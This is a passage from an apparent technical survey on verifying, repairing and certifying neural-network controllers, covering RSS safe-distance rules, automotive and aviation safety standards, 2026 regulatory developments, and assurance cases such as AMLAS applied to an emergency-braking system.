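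Simulated runs take less computation, but they can miss rare failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* describes a car controller that had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs. If those runs were independent, its failure rate could still be 0.3%. Reachability analysis could not prove the controller safe and found a possible violation after three control steps. This could be a failure that the runs missed or an effect of the analysis's over-approximation.

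After a repair, the count of test runs restarts from zero. Engineers should rerun the old failures to check the repair, but those runs can't count towards the new total because the repair was fitted to those failures.

### Changing the weights without breaking what works

*Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) defines repair as changing or replacing parts of a system so that it reaches a level of performance it previously lacked. For a neural controller, the most direct method is to add the failing states to the training data, paired with better commands, and continue training.

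Before repairing a controller in a closed loop, engineers have to find out which command was wrong. If a car can no longer stop in time, correcting the last command is useless because the mistake happened earlier.

A repair can also break behaviour that was correct. Suppose a controller commands $-kx$ and the plant adds the command to the state $x$. From $x = 1$, the next state must be at most 0.4, which requires $k \ge 0.6$. From $x = 2$, the command must not exceed 1 in size, which requires $k \le 0.5$. With $k = 0.5$ the controller fails from $x = 1$, and raising $k$ to 0.6 fixes that failure but makes the controller fail from $x = 2$. No value of $k$ meets both requirements. A network has more weights to adjust, but the requirements at different starting states can still conflict.

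A repair can be proved correct if the required outputs are known. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use the fact that a ReLU network's output changes linearly with the weights of any one layer if the on-off pattern of its neurons stays fixed. Their repaired network computes this pattern with the original weights and its values with the new ones. A linear program can then find the smallest change to a layer that corrects the outputs at chosen points or throughout whole regions. Their tests included an ACAS Xu network. However, the guarantee is open-loop, so it does not rule out a collision after the repair.

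Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, judge a repair by complete trajectories. They divide the starting states into regions and use a verifier such as Verisig to find the regions from which the controller provably succeeds. Their algorithm then repairs the failing regions one at a time, changing the weights at random by simulated annealing, with a penalty that keeps the proven regions from failing. The verifier then checks all the regions again.

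The method repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for an underwater vehicle and 23.5% for Mountain Car, and the regions proven before the repair still passed afterwards. Because the verifier can reject a safe region, Lu and colleagues estimate repairs by sampling, and count a region as repaired if every sampled start in it succeeds. Some regions are classed as neither proven nor failing, because the verifier can't prove them but no sampled start fails. Under the researchers' definitions, nothing protects these regions during the repair.

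### Repair guided by a failed proof

ReachECO, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, works for controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. It uses the reachable sets to find where to intervene:

1. Compute the reachable sets forwards until one of them touches an unsafe state.
2. Look for a different command at that step that avoids it.
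3. If there is none, go back one step and look for commands that keep the system safe for one step longer. Repeat this as far as necessary.
4. Choose one command for each cell so that all the repairs work together, and stay close to the original controller.
5. Continue the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

If the process ends with a repaired controller, the last forward analysis also proves that the controller is safe. The repair changes commands only in the repaired cells, although a trajectory that passes through one of them may continue differently.

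ReachECO repaired all five cruise-control networks in the study and proved them safe for unlimited time behind a lead car travelling at constant speed. When it was given the states from which a collision was unavoidable, it took about two seconds and changed about 8% of the cells. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures took 25 seconds and changed about 97%. Without that information, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed about 13%. Another method, which continued training on simulated runs, produced no controller that was safe in every test.

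For the car with 1,000 clean runs, ReachECO obtained a proof after changing 39 cells in 42 seconds. Simulated trajectories almost never visited several of these cells, so some of the changes may have altered behaviour that was already safe, only to make the proof succeed.

Engineers can't apply these exact patches directly to ordinary neural networks, which have no separate command for each cell. Searching many steps back also takes a lot of computation, and the test systems had few state variables.

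### Training a controller to be easy to verify

Engineers can also account for verification during training, as certified training does for Lyapunov functions. Two networks can give identical commands and still differ in how easy they are to verify. For $x$ between 0 and 1, suppose one network computes $-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with one neuron and the other computes $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 5.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with two. Interval arithmetic bounds the first network's output by $[-0.5, 0]$ and the second's by $[-5.5, 5]$. Training that penalises wide bounds would favour the first network, with no loss of performance.

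Set-based training applies this idea by replacing each training state with a small set of states around it. The training procedure updates the weights using the outputs for the whole set. The competition's navigation benchmark, in which a robot avoids an obstacle on its way to a goal, tests the effect with two controllers of the same size, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One had ordinary reinforcement learning and the other set-based training. Sasaki and colleagues report these times for 2026:

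| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result listed | 33 s |

CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, mainly because the standard one required repeated splitting. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one, but verified the set-trained one only six times as fast. The set-trained controller was easier to verify with every tool that handled both. Since there was only one controller of each kind, some of the difference could come from chance in training.

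A controller can be easier to verify and still be unsafe. In the competition's double-pendulum benchmark, the controller labelled "more robust" violates its specification, while the "less robust" one satisfies a looser specification.

### Does provability cost performance?

The navigation results leave this question open because they compare only verification times. Both controllers reach the goal, but one might do so faster or with less effort.

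ReachECO's repairs raised the cruise controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. These controllers were unsafe to begin with, so the comparison does not show how much performance a controller that already worked well would lose if it were changed to make a proof possible. By contrast, Julian and Kochenderfer's retrained HorizontalCAS networks gave more alerts, and Cai and colleagues' car braked slightly worse with the less frequent commands that made it easier to verify.

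Limiting how quickly commands can change is most likely to reduce performance when the best behaviour involves sudden changes. For example, a car might need to accelerate at 2 m/s² and then brake at 6 m/s² as late as possible. If training limits the command to changing by 0.5 m/s² per metre travelled, the car needs 16 m to go from full acceleration to full braking, so it has to start slowing down earlier and loses time. For a robot that has several seconds to get round one obstacle, gentler commands may work just as well.

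## Safe-distance rules and automotive standards

How late a car can safely brake also depends on what the driver in front might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns assumptions about other drivers into rules that a program can check while the car is moving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

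Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wanted an alternative to demonstrating safety by miles driven. They set a target of at most one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, which they estimated was a thousand times better than human drivers. They calculated that testing for this would take about 30 billion miles, repeated after every change to the planning software. Under the 3/n rule from the previous section, 95% confidence would take about 90 billion miles.

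RSS is designed so that a car never causes an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will avoid every accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other vehicles from hitting it.

### Rules, proper response and blame

RSS formalises five rules of ordinary driving:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
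5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

For each pair of cars, RSS defines a safe distance along the road and another across it. The situation is dangerous only if the cars are closer than the safe distance in both directions. For example, cars driving side by side are always too close along the road, but this is not dangerous until one drifts towards the other.

The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that has come too close to the one ahead must brake after a set response time, and keep braking until the distance is safe again. If two neighbouring cars drift towards each other, both must stop moving sideways. A car with many neighbours calculates its response to each one separately and applies the strictest limit. This works only because the responses never conflict. If RSS also required drivers to speed up when someone approached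 fast from behind, a driver might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

A driver who fails to respond properly is responsible for the resulting collision, even if they have priority. For example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove, by induction over dangerous situations, that no collisions occur if everyone complies with the rules. Every collision begins with a dangerous situation, and the proper responses end each such situation without a collision.

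### The following distance

Suppose a car at speed $v_r$ follows another at speed $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate $B$ while the rear car is still accelerating at $a$. After a response time $\rho$, the rear driver brakes at $b$ or harder.

The front car stops after $v_f^2/2B$. During the response time the rear car travels $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches the speed $v_r + a\rho$. It then needs another $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b$ to stop. The gap must cover the difference:

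$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right\}.$$

This is the condition for full acceleration from the earlier stopping envelope, with $\rho$ as the control period and the point where the front car would come to rest as the forbidden point.

For two cars at 30 m/s with $\rho$ = 1 s, $a$ = 2, $b$ = 4 and $B$ = 8 m/s², the formula gives 31 + 128 − 56.25, or about 103 m. Changing one value at a time gives:

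| Change | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 79 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 114 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 159 m |

If every car is 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour with 103 m gaps and 1,660 with 60 m gaps. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to assume good brakes. But a car that keeps a 60 m gap and can brake at only 4 m/s² can hit the stationary front car at 18.5 m/s. The theorem is valid for either value of $b$, so it can't be used to choose between them.

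The formula also has a condition that is easy to miss. The proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is sure to. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that without this condition the cars can collide while both are still moving, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point lies behind the front car's. They then require at least

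$$(v_r - v_f)\rho + \tfrac12(a+B)\rho^2 + \frac{c^2}{2(b-B)}, \qquad c = v_r - v_f + (a+B)\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the closing speed at the end of the response time. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, with the other values as before. The original formula permits a gap of zero, but the cars collide unless the gap is at least 7.5 m.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes the rule for a single lane in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for the control envelopes, and proves that no collisions occur. It also translates the model into Python code while preserving the proof, so engineers can compare the model with a simulator.

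### The premises of the safety argument

The claim that a car following RSS will not cause a collision has five premises:

1. The car can brake as hard as the formula assumes.
2. Other road users stay within the assumed limits.
3. The car measures distances and speeds correctly.
4. Road users it cannot see behave reasonably.
5. RSS has a suitable rule for every situation the car meets.

Braking depends on the road as well as the car. On a downhill slope of angle $\theta$ with friction coefficient $\mu$, the maximum deceleration is about $g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration. With $\mu$ = 0.1, typical of ice, this is zero on a 10% slope, so no following distance is safe if the front car regains grip and stops. Cornering also uses some of the friction available for braking. If the tyres can supply 7 m/s² in total, a car at 30 m/s in a bend of 200 m radius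 has only about 5.4 m/s² left for braking.

A car that always assumed the worst road conditions would be too cautious to be useful. Koopman and colleagues instead divide the operational design domain, the conditions under which the car is meant to drive, into small parts with strict limits. Dry, level road might be one part and wet road another. Engineers can prove the car safe in each part separately, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified which part it is in.

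This keeps probabilities out of the braking formula, but conditions can change during braking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 32 m/s stops in 85 m. If it reaches a slippery patch at 16 m/s and can then brake at only 2 m/s², its total stopping distance is 128 m.

The limits assumed for other drivers are partly conventions. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g, but owners can fit better brakes and tyres, and some tyre materials have friction coefficients above 1. If the front car brakes harder than $B$, the proof no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, since a very large $B$ would disrupt normal traffic.

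IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard they might brake or how quickly they respond, but it does not fix the numbers. One manufacturer could assume that the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and another 10 m/s², which changes the required gap from 103 m to 114 m. The standard makes these choices visible, so a regulator can ask for the reasons behind them.

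Measurement errors change the gap that the formula requires. If the sensor reads the front car's speed as 31 m/s instead of 30, the required gap shrinks by about 4 m, and if the network misses the front car, the program requires no gap at all. The Mobileye researchers rely on redundant sensors and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them. The arithmetic is plausible if two systems fail independently, since each could then fail as often as once in about 30,000 hours. But that independence is doubtful, as it was for the redundant sensors on the taxiing aircraft.

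Hidden road users are harder to account for. A driver whose view is blocked by a building could never pull out of a side road if they had to allow for a hidden car travelling at any speed. RSS therefore lets the driver assume an upper limit on the hidden car's speed. With 60 m of the main road in view, a car at 50 km/h arrives after 4.3 s and one at 80 km/h after 2.7 s.

A second case shows that two cars can collide without either being responsible. Suppose the front car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car. The 60 m gap is enough only if the follower can also use the 56 m that the front car would need to stop. The stationary car blocks that distance, so the follower can hit it at about 25 m/s. Under RSS, the follower is not at fault, because it may assume that the front car keeps a safe distance from anything ahead. The theorem still holds because the front car broke this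 rule, even though it was not in the collision.

This case also shows that avoiding blame is different from avoiding harm. Rule 5 narrows the gap between them by requiring an evasive manoeuvre when one exists. However, the car plans that manoeuvre as if the other driver will carry on as before, and a driver who has just made a mistake may behave differently.

### Rules that also reach a goal

Following RSS does not ensure that the car gets anywhere. Suppose a car has a fault and must stop on the hard shoulder. It could brake to a standstill in the middle lane without hitting anyone, but that would defeat the purpose. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an extension called goal-aware RSS, which proves statements of the form

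$$[P]\ \alpha\ [Q] : S .$$

This means that if $P$ holds at the start, then the manoeuvre $\alpha$ ends, $Q$ holds when it does, and the safety condition $S$ holds throughout. Proofs for successive manoeuvres combine in the same way as those for the racetrack segments.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains how engineers work backwards from the stopping place. For example, a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m of shoulder to stop. If each lane change takes 4 s at that speed, the car must begin the last one 130 m before the stopping place and the one before that at 210 m. Each change also needs safe gaps to the surrounding cars, so the starting condition depends on traffic as well as distance.

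*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) notes that each type of scenario needs its own rule and its own proof. A formal logic lets a computer check these proofs and lets engineers reuse parts of them, but nobody can list every scenario in advance. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the more basic objection that the original rules were not stated in a logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. It restates them in a logic of obligations and permissions.

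### Checking each manoeuvre before driving it

A program can also check the car's actual plan instead of applying a rule derived beforehand. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) describe such a method in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*. It repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. Compute every place that each other road user could legally reach at each moment of the next few seconds.
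2. Check that the planned path stays clear of these places.
3. Look for a fallback manoeuvre that starts from the planned path, ends in a safe state such as a standstill, and also stays clear.
4. If both checks succeed in time, follow the new plan. Otherwise carry out the fallback from the last plan that passed.

The car always has a verified escape maneuver available. The proof uses the same induction that justifies switching to a trusted controller, and the planner can again be a neural network.

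The method computes reachable sets for other road users. A pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 6 m of their starting point after 3 s. Without traffic rules, the car would have to avoid that whole circle, even if the pedestrian is on the pavement. The method therefore excludes illegal behaviour at first, and drops a restriction for any road user seen violating it.

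RSS needs only a formula for each pair of cars, and its standard response is to brake in a prescribed way. Online verification takes more computation but uses the real layout of the road, so it can find a fallback that steers around an obstacle. It also depends less on someone having derived a rule for the situation. Like RSS, it still relies on assumptions about friction, sensors and hidden traffic. Pek and colleagues tested the method on recorded city traffic, including a left turn and pedestrians stepping into the road, and the car caused no collisions. Recorded road users cannot react to the car's choices, so these tests do not cover its effect on other drivers.

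### What the standards ask of a learned component

Automotive standards treat safety as a property of the whole vehicle and its development, and none of the four main standards requires a closed-loop proof. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Standard | Main concern | Demand on a learned component | Possible use of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Hardware faults and software errors | Traceable safety requirements for its software and computer | Correctness of the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them |
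| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in a system that has no fault | A search for conditions in which it performs badly | Safety in all scenarios that meet the proof's assumptions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI, suitable data and an argument that the risk is acceptable | Bounds on a network's output or on the closed loop |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The autonomous vehicle as a whole | Evidence for its part in the vehicle's safety case | Support for a particular claim, with the assumptions justified separately |

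ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning that the electronics and software work as designed. It lists formal verification among its recommended methods for software at the two highest risk levels. Formal verification suits a small monitor with a written specification much better than a neural network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a functionally safe car can still crash because its program makes a bad decision.

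Such decisions come under ISO 21448, which covers "safety of the intended functionality". The racing car that crashed because shiny walls reflected its laser beams is a typical case, since none of its parts had failed. Koopman and colleagues describe a draft of the standard that divides scenarios into four groups, by whether they are safe and whether engineers know it. A proof can move many scenarios into the group that engineers know to be safe, but it cannot reveal dangerous scenarios that its model leaves out, such as reflected beams. Engineers still need to search for those on real roads.

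ISO/PAS 8800 applies the ideas of both standards to machine learning. An open-loop proof could show that a network meets one of its AI safety requirements, but not that the car is safe. A PAS is a specification that ISO publishes ahead of a full standard and reviews after three years, so its text may change.

UL 4600 leaves the choice of technology and evidence largely to the manufacturer, who must argue in a safety case that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An RSS proof could support the claim that the car keeps a safe distance. The manufacturer would also need evidence that the brakes achieve the deceleration $b$ on the permitted roads, and a way to find out if they stop doing so.

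### Regulation in late 2026

The first worldwide rules for automated driving take a similar approach. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved two versions in separate votes on 24 June 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, one version belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. The other belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition.

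The 1958 version, draft Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of 62) object. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

The driving system must pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This goes further than RSS, because a careful driver also avoids some accidents that would have been someone else's fault.

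According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A proof could therefore count as evidence but not replace testing, because manufacturers must validate the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes for the 1998 version. It is uncertain how much weight approval authorities will give to a proof. Guidance on evidence was still a draft in the spring, with a revised version due in September.

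The EU amended its approval rules for fully automated vehicles in March 2026. China is preparing mandatory standards that build on the global rules for automated driving systems with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for the first one. NHTSA also exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight existing standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers. This was the first such exemption for commercial robotaxis, though Zoox still needs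 permission from individual states.

Most of NHTSA's other proposals in 2026 adapt old rules to vehicles without a driver. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that the agency proposed new lighting rules in October and scheduled a workshop on automated driving for 1 and 2 December. In June it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles and, on the same day, proposed new wording for the brake standard. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out the new wording, under which vehicles without manual controls would no longer need a brake pedal but would still have to stop within the same distance.

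For these vehicles, NHTSA would measure the stopping distance from the moment the driving system sends the braking command. This test could provide evidence for $b$ in the RSS formula, at least on the test surface. It would not measure all of $\rho$, because the measurement starts only after the car has detected that the one ahead is braking.

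## Certification in aviation and assurance cases

An aircraft design, including its software, needs approval from an aviation authority before it enters service, whereas carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles. Developers must trace everything the software does to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets each requirement, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

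### How avionics software gets approved

The standard for this work is DO-178C, which both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. A safety assessment first gives each piece of software a design assurance level, based on the worst that its failure could cause. Level A means the loss of the aircraft, Level D a minor problem such as extra work for the crew, and Level E no effect on safety. DO-178C sets 26 objectives at Level D and 71 at Level A. The main steps are:

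1. Write high-level requirements and refine them until a programmer can code from them.
2. Link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. The backward links expose functions that nobody asked for.
3. Derive tests from the requirements.
4. Measure which code the tests execute. Code that never runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

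A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some tests and reviews with mathematical proofs. The proof method must be sound, and developers must justify every assumption. They still have to run tests on the real hardware. To replace the coverage measurement in step 4 with a proof, they must also show that their set of requirements is complete.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, compare how the two authorities deal with neural networks. The first difficulty is linking requirements to code, because an engineer cannot point to the weights that make an ACAS Xu network turn away from an intruder ahead.

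Coverage measurement also loses its value for neural networks. Suppose a hand-written cruise controller contains the line "if the gap is below 52 m, brake". A test with a gap of 60 m never executes the braking command, so measuring coverage shows that a test is missing. A network, however, performs the same multiplications for every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage.

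DO-333 alone does not solve the problem, because a proof must show that a stated requirement holds, and a network trained on examples rarely has a complete set of requirements.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which its 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) defines as planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The network must then meet its requirements, including on data it has not seen before.

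EASA sorts applications by how much authority the system has. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decision and carries it out. At Level 2, it can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all. A collision-avoidance network would probably be Level 1 if it only advised a pilot, and Level 3 if a drone followed its advice without a pilot.

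Engineers also have to state the conditions in which the system will operate. The operational domain describes these conditions for the whole system, such as the permitted airports and weather. The operational design domain describes them for the "AI/ML constituent", meaning the network and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs. For a taxiing aircraft, the design domain would add properties of the camera image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The design domain's limits can be narrower than the system's (the network might work only in lighter rain, for instance), and one limit can depend on another.

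The work follows a W-shaped process, which adds a second V to the V-shaped diagram that engineers use for ordinary development:

1. Define the constituent's requirements, its operational design domain and the quality its data must have.
2. Collect, label and check the data, and divide it into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Train the network and verify the result on the development computers. This is the middle peak of the W.
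4. Convert the network for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
5. Verify the converted network, then the complete constituent against its requirements.

One objective in step 3, LM-04, calls for a numerical bound on how well the network generalises. A standard bound of this kind comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a network gives wrong answers on a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ independent test inputs, its true error rate $p$ satisfies, with confidence $1-\delta$,

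$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 10,000 test inputs and 95% confidence, the true rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate. The bound assumes inputs in service come from the same source as the test inputs.

For now, EASA accepts supervised learning only below Levels A and B, because it has no established way to meet some objectives at the highest levels. This excludes many uses where a closed-loop proof would be most valuable, such as a network that is the only safeguard against a collision. Issue 02 also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which was used to train the racing-car controllers. The ACAS Xu networks were trained on a table of scores, so their training method would be acceptable, but their safety role might not be.

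Engineers also cannot lower the assurance level of an individual part inside an AI/ML constituent. For example, they could not put a simple monitor inside a Level C constituent and then develop the network to Level D. The wording leaves open whether a monitor outside the constituent could justify a lower level for the whole constituent.

### Draft rules in Europe

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, describing it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

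Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 applications. The consultation ended on 12 August.

Engineers also need an industry standard that offers an accepted way to meet the rules. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing one under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target and reported about 1,800 comments on the first SAE ballot. The standard had not appeared by October 2026, when EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft due on 31 December.

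The first edition will cover only networks that learn offline from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only at Level C or below. For air traffic management, the draft allows one assurance level higher than EASA's 2024 guidance does, so a developer could follow the standard and still not qualify for approval. A report on how reinforcement learning would fit into the standard is due in June 2027.

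### The FAA and a network that suggests altitudes

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and starts with learned systems in less critical roles.

The best-documented project is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a low-risk Level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence is needed to certify a neural network. The company submitted the network's design, its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which records an agreed way of showing compliance.

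A regulator can approve an issue paper without approving the product. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned systems by the end of 2025, but EASA (2026) mentioned none when it described its work to Asian and Pacific authorities in September.

The FAA's main reservation about the draft standard is that it concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. The agency wants requirements for six properties of the network: precision, behaviour inside and outside the design domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small input changes and completeness of the data. Formal methods fit this approach well, since a robustness proof bounds sensitivity. Ford, who describes the Collins project in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, similarly argues that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its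 effect on safety, whether or not it uses a network.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new standards and certification processes written specifically for AI.

### Formal methods in worked cases

EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing for maintenance crews on the ground. The project showed that formal methods, with supporting statistics, can provide evidence about the network's stability, robustness and whether it behaves as intended. For a bearing, intended behaviour might mean that stronger vibration never increases the predicted life. But the partners concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. The project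 also gives no experience with closed loops, because the estimator doesn't control anything.

EASA's next research project, MLEAP, looked for practical ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology institute LNE and the verification company Numalis spent two years studying representative data, generalisation and robustness (EASA, 2024). They tested methods on aviation examples and proposed a development pipeline that follows the W-shaped process. The *MLEAP Final Report* presents the outcome as recommendations, so an applicant still has to agree with the authority on what will satisfy the objectives.

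Verifiers can supplement testing. Cofer describes how he and his colleagues used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They found that the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction and closer than 2,750 m, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A finding like the second would be useful to a certification authority even without a complete proof, because it shows unintended behaviour that the designers have to correct or explain.

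*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that combines neural networks with part of the original ACAS Xu tables. The controller uses the networks only where formal verification has shown that they agree with the tables, and looks up the advice in the tables elsewhere. This largely avoids the problem of missing requirements, because the tables already specify what the networks should do. The safety argument then depends on the tables being safe, since a network that copied an unsafe entry would still pass verification.

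### Which objectives a closed-loop proof could meet

None of these cases used a closed-loop proof as certification evidence, and EASA has not said how much weight it would give one. The objectives suggest where such a proof could help.

| EASA objective | Possible contribution of a closed-loop proof | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements for the network (DA-02) | The largest error that the vehicle can tolerate | Whether the requirement for the vehicle is right |
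| Operational design domain (DA-03, DA-07) | An exact list of assumptions to compare with it | Whether the domain leaves out a condition that matters |
| Data quality (DA-04, DM-07, DM-08) | None | All of it |
| Performance (LM-02, LM-05) | Behaviour from every state in the starting set | Anything the specification omits |
| Generalisation (LM-04) | A guarantee for every input, if a formula can describe the inputs | Camera images |
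| Conversion to the aircraft's computer (LM-06) | A guarantee for the converted network, if the tool analysed that version | The conversion, if the tool analysed the original |

Engineers often store a network's weights with fewer digits on a small computer, and the effect of this rounding is easy to overlook. If two advisories have scores of 10.02 and 10.01, a rounding error of 0.01 in each score can reverse their order and make the aircraft turn the other way. A proof about the original network does not rule this out.

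EASA relies on expert review of the operational design domain, including conditions defined in words, such as the weather. The certification process thus uses expert judgement to fill the gap that earlier proofs about camera images left open.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Somebody has to explain why all these separate pieces of evidence add up to a safe aircraft or car. An assurance case sets out that explanation as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has four kinds of part:

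- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "on dry roads in daylight, the car does not hit a pedestrian because it brakes too late".
- An argument gives the reason why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.
- Evidence supports the smallest claims. It can be a test record, a proof or an inspection.
- A defeater is a reason to doubt. It may show that a claim is false, as a recorded crash would, or that the evidence does not support it, for example because all the test images come from one afternoon.

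UL 4600 requires an assurance case for autonomous vehicles. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues built safety arguments for a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. They used the Overarching Properties, an alternative to long lists of objectives. These require the developer to show that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the system behaves as specified, and that any other behaviour does no unacceptable harm. A closed-loop proof is mostly relevant to the second property.

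### AMLAS and an emergency-braking system

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building an assurance case for a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021, and the committee behind the draft aviation standard drew on it. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied it to SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. A radar detects an object ahead, a neural network classifies it as a pedestrian or not from a camera image, and the car brakes if a collision is close.

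AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces documents and a part of the argument:

1. Scoping states what the network must contribute to the safety of the whole system. SMIRK has to brake for a pedestrian on a collision course, but not for anything else, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.
2. Requirements turn this into measurable limits, such as how many pedestrians the network may miss within a given distance.
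3. Data management shows that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. SMIRK's images came from the simulator.
4. Model learning records how the developers trained and selected the network.
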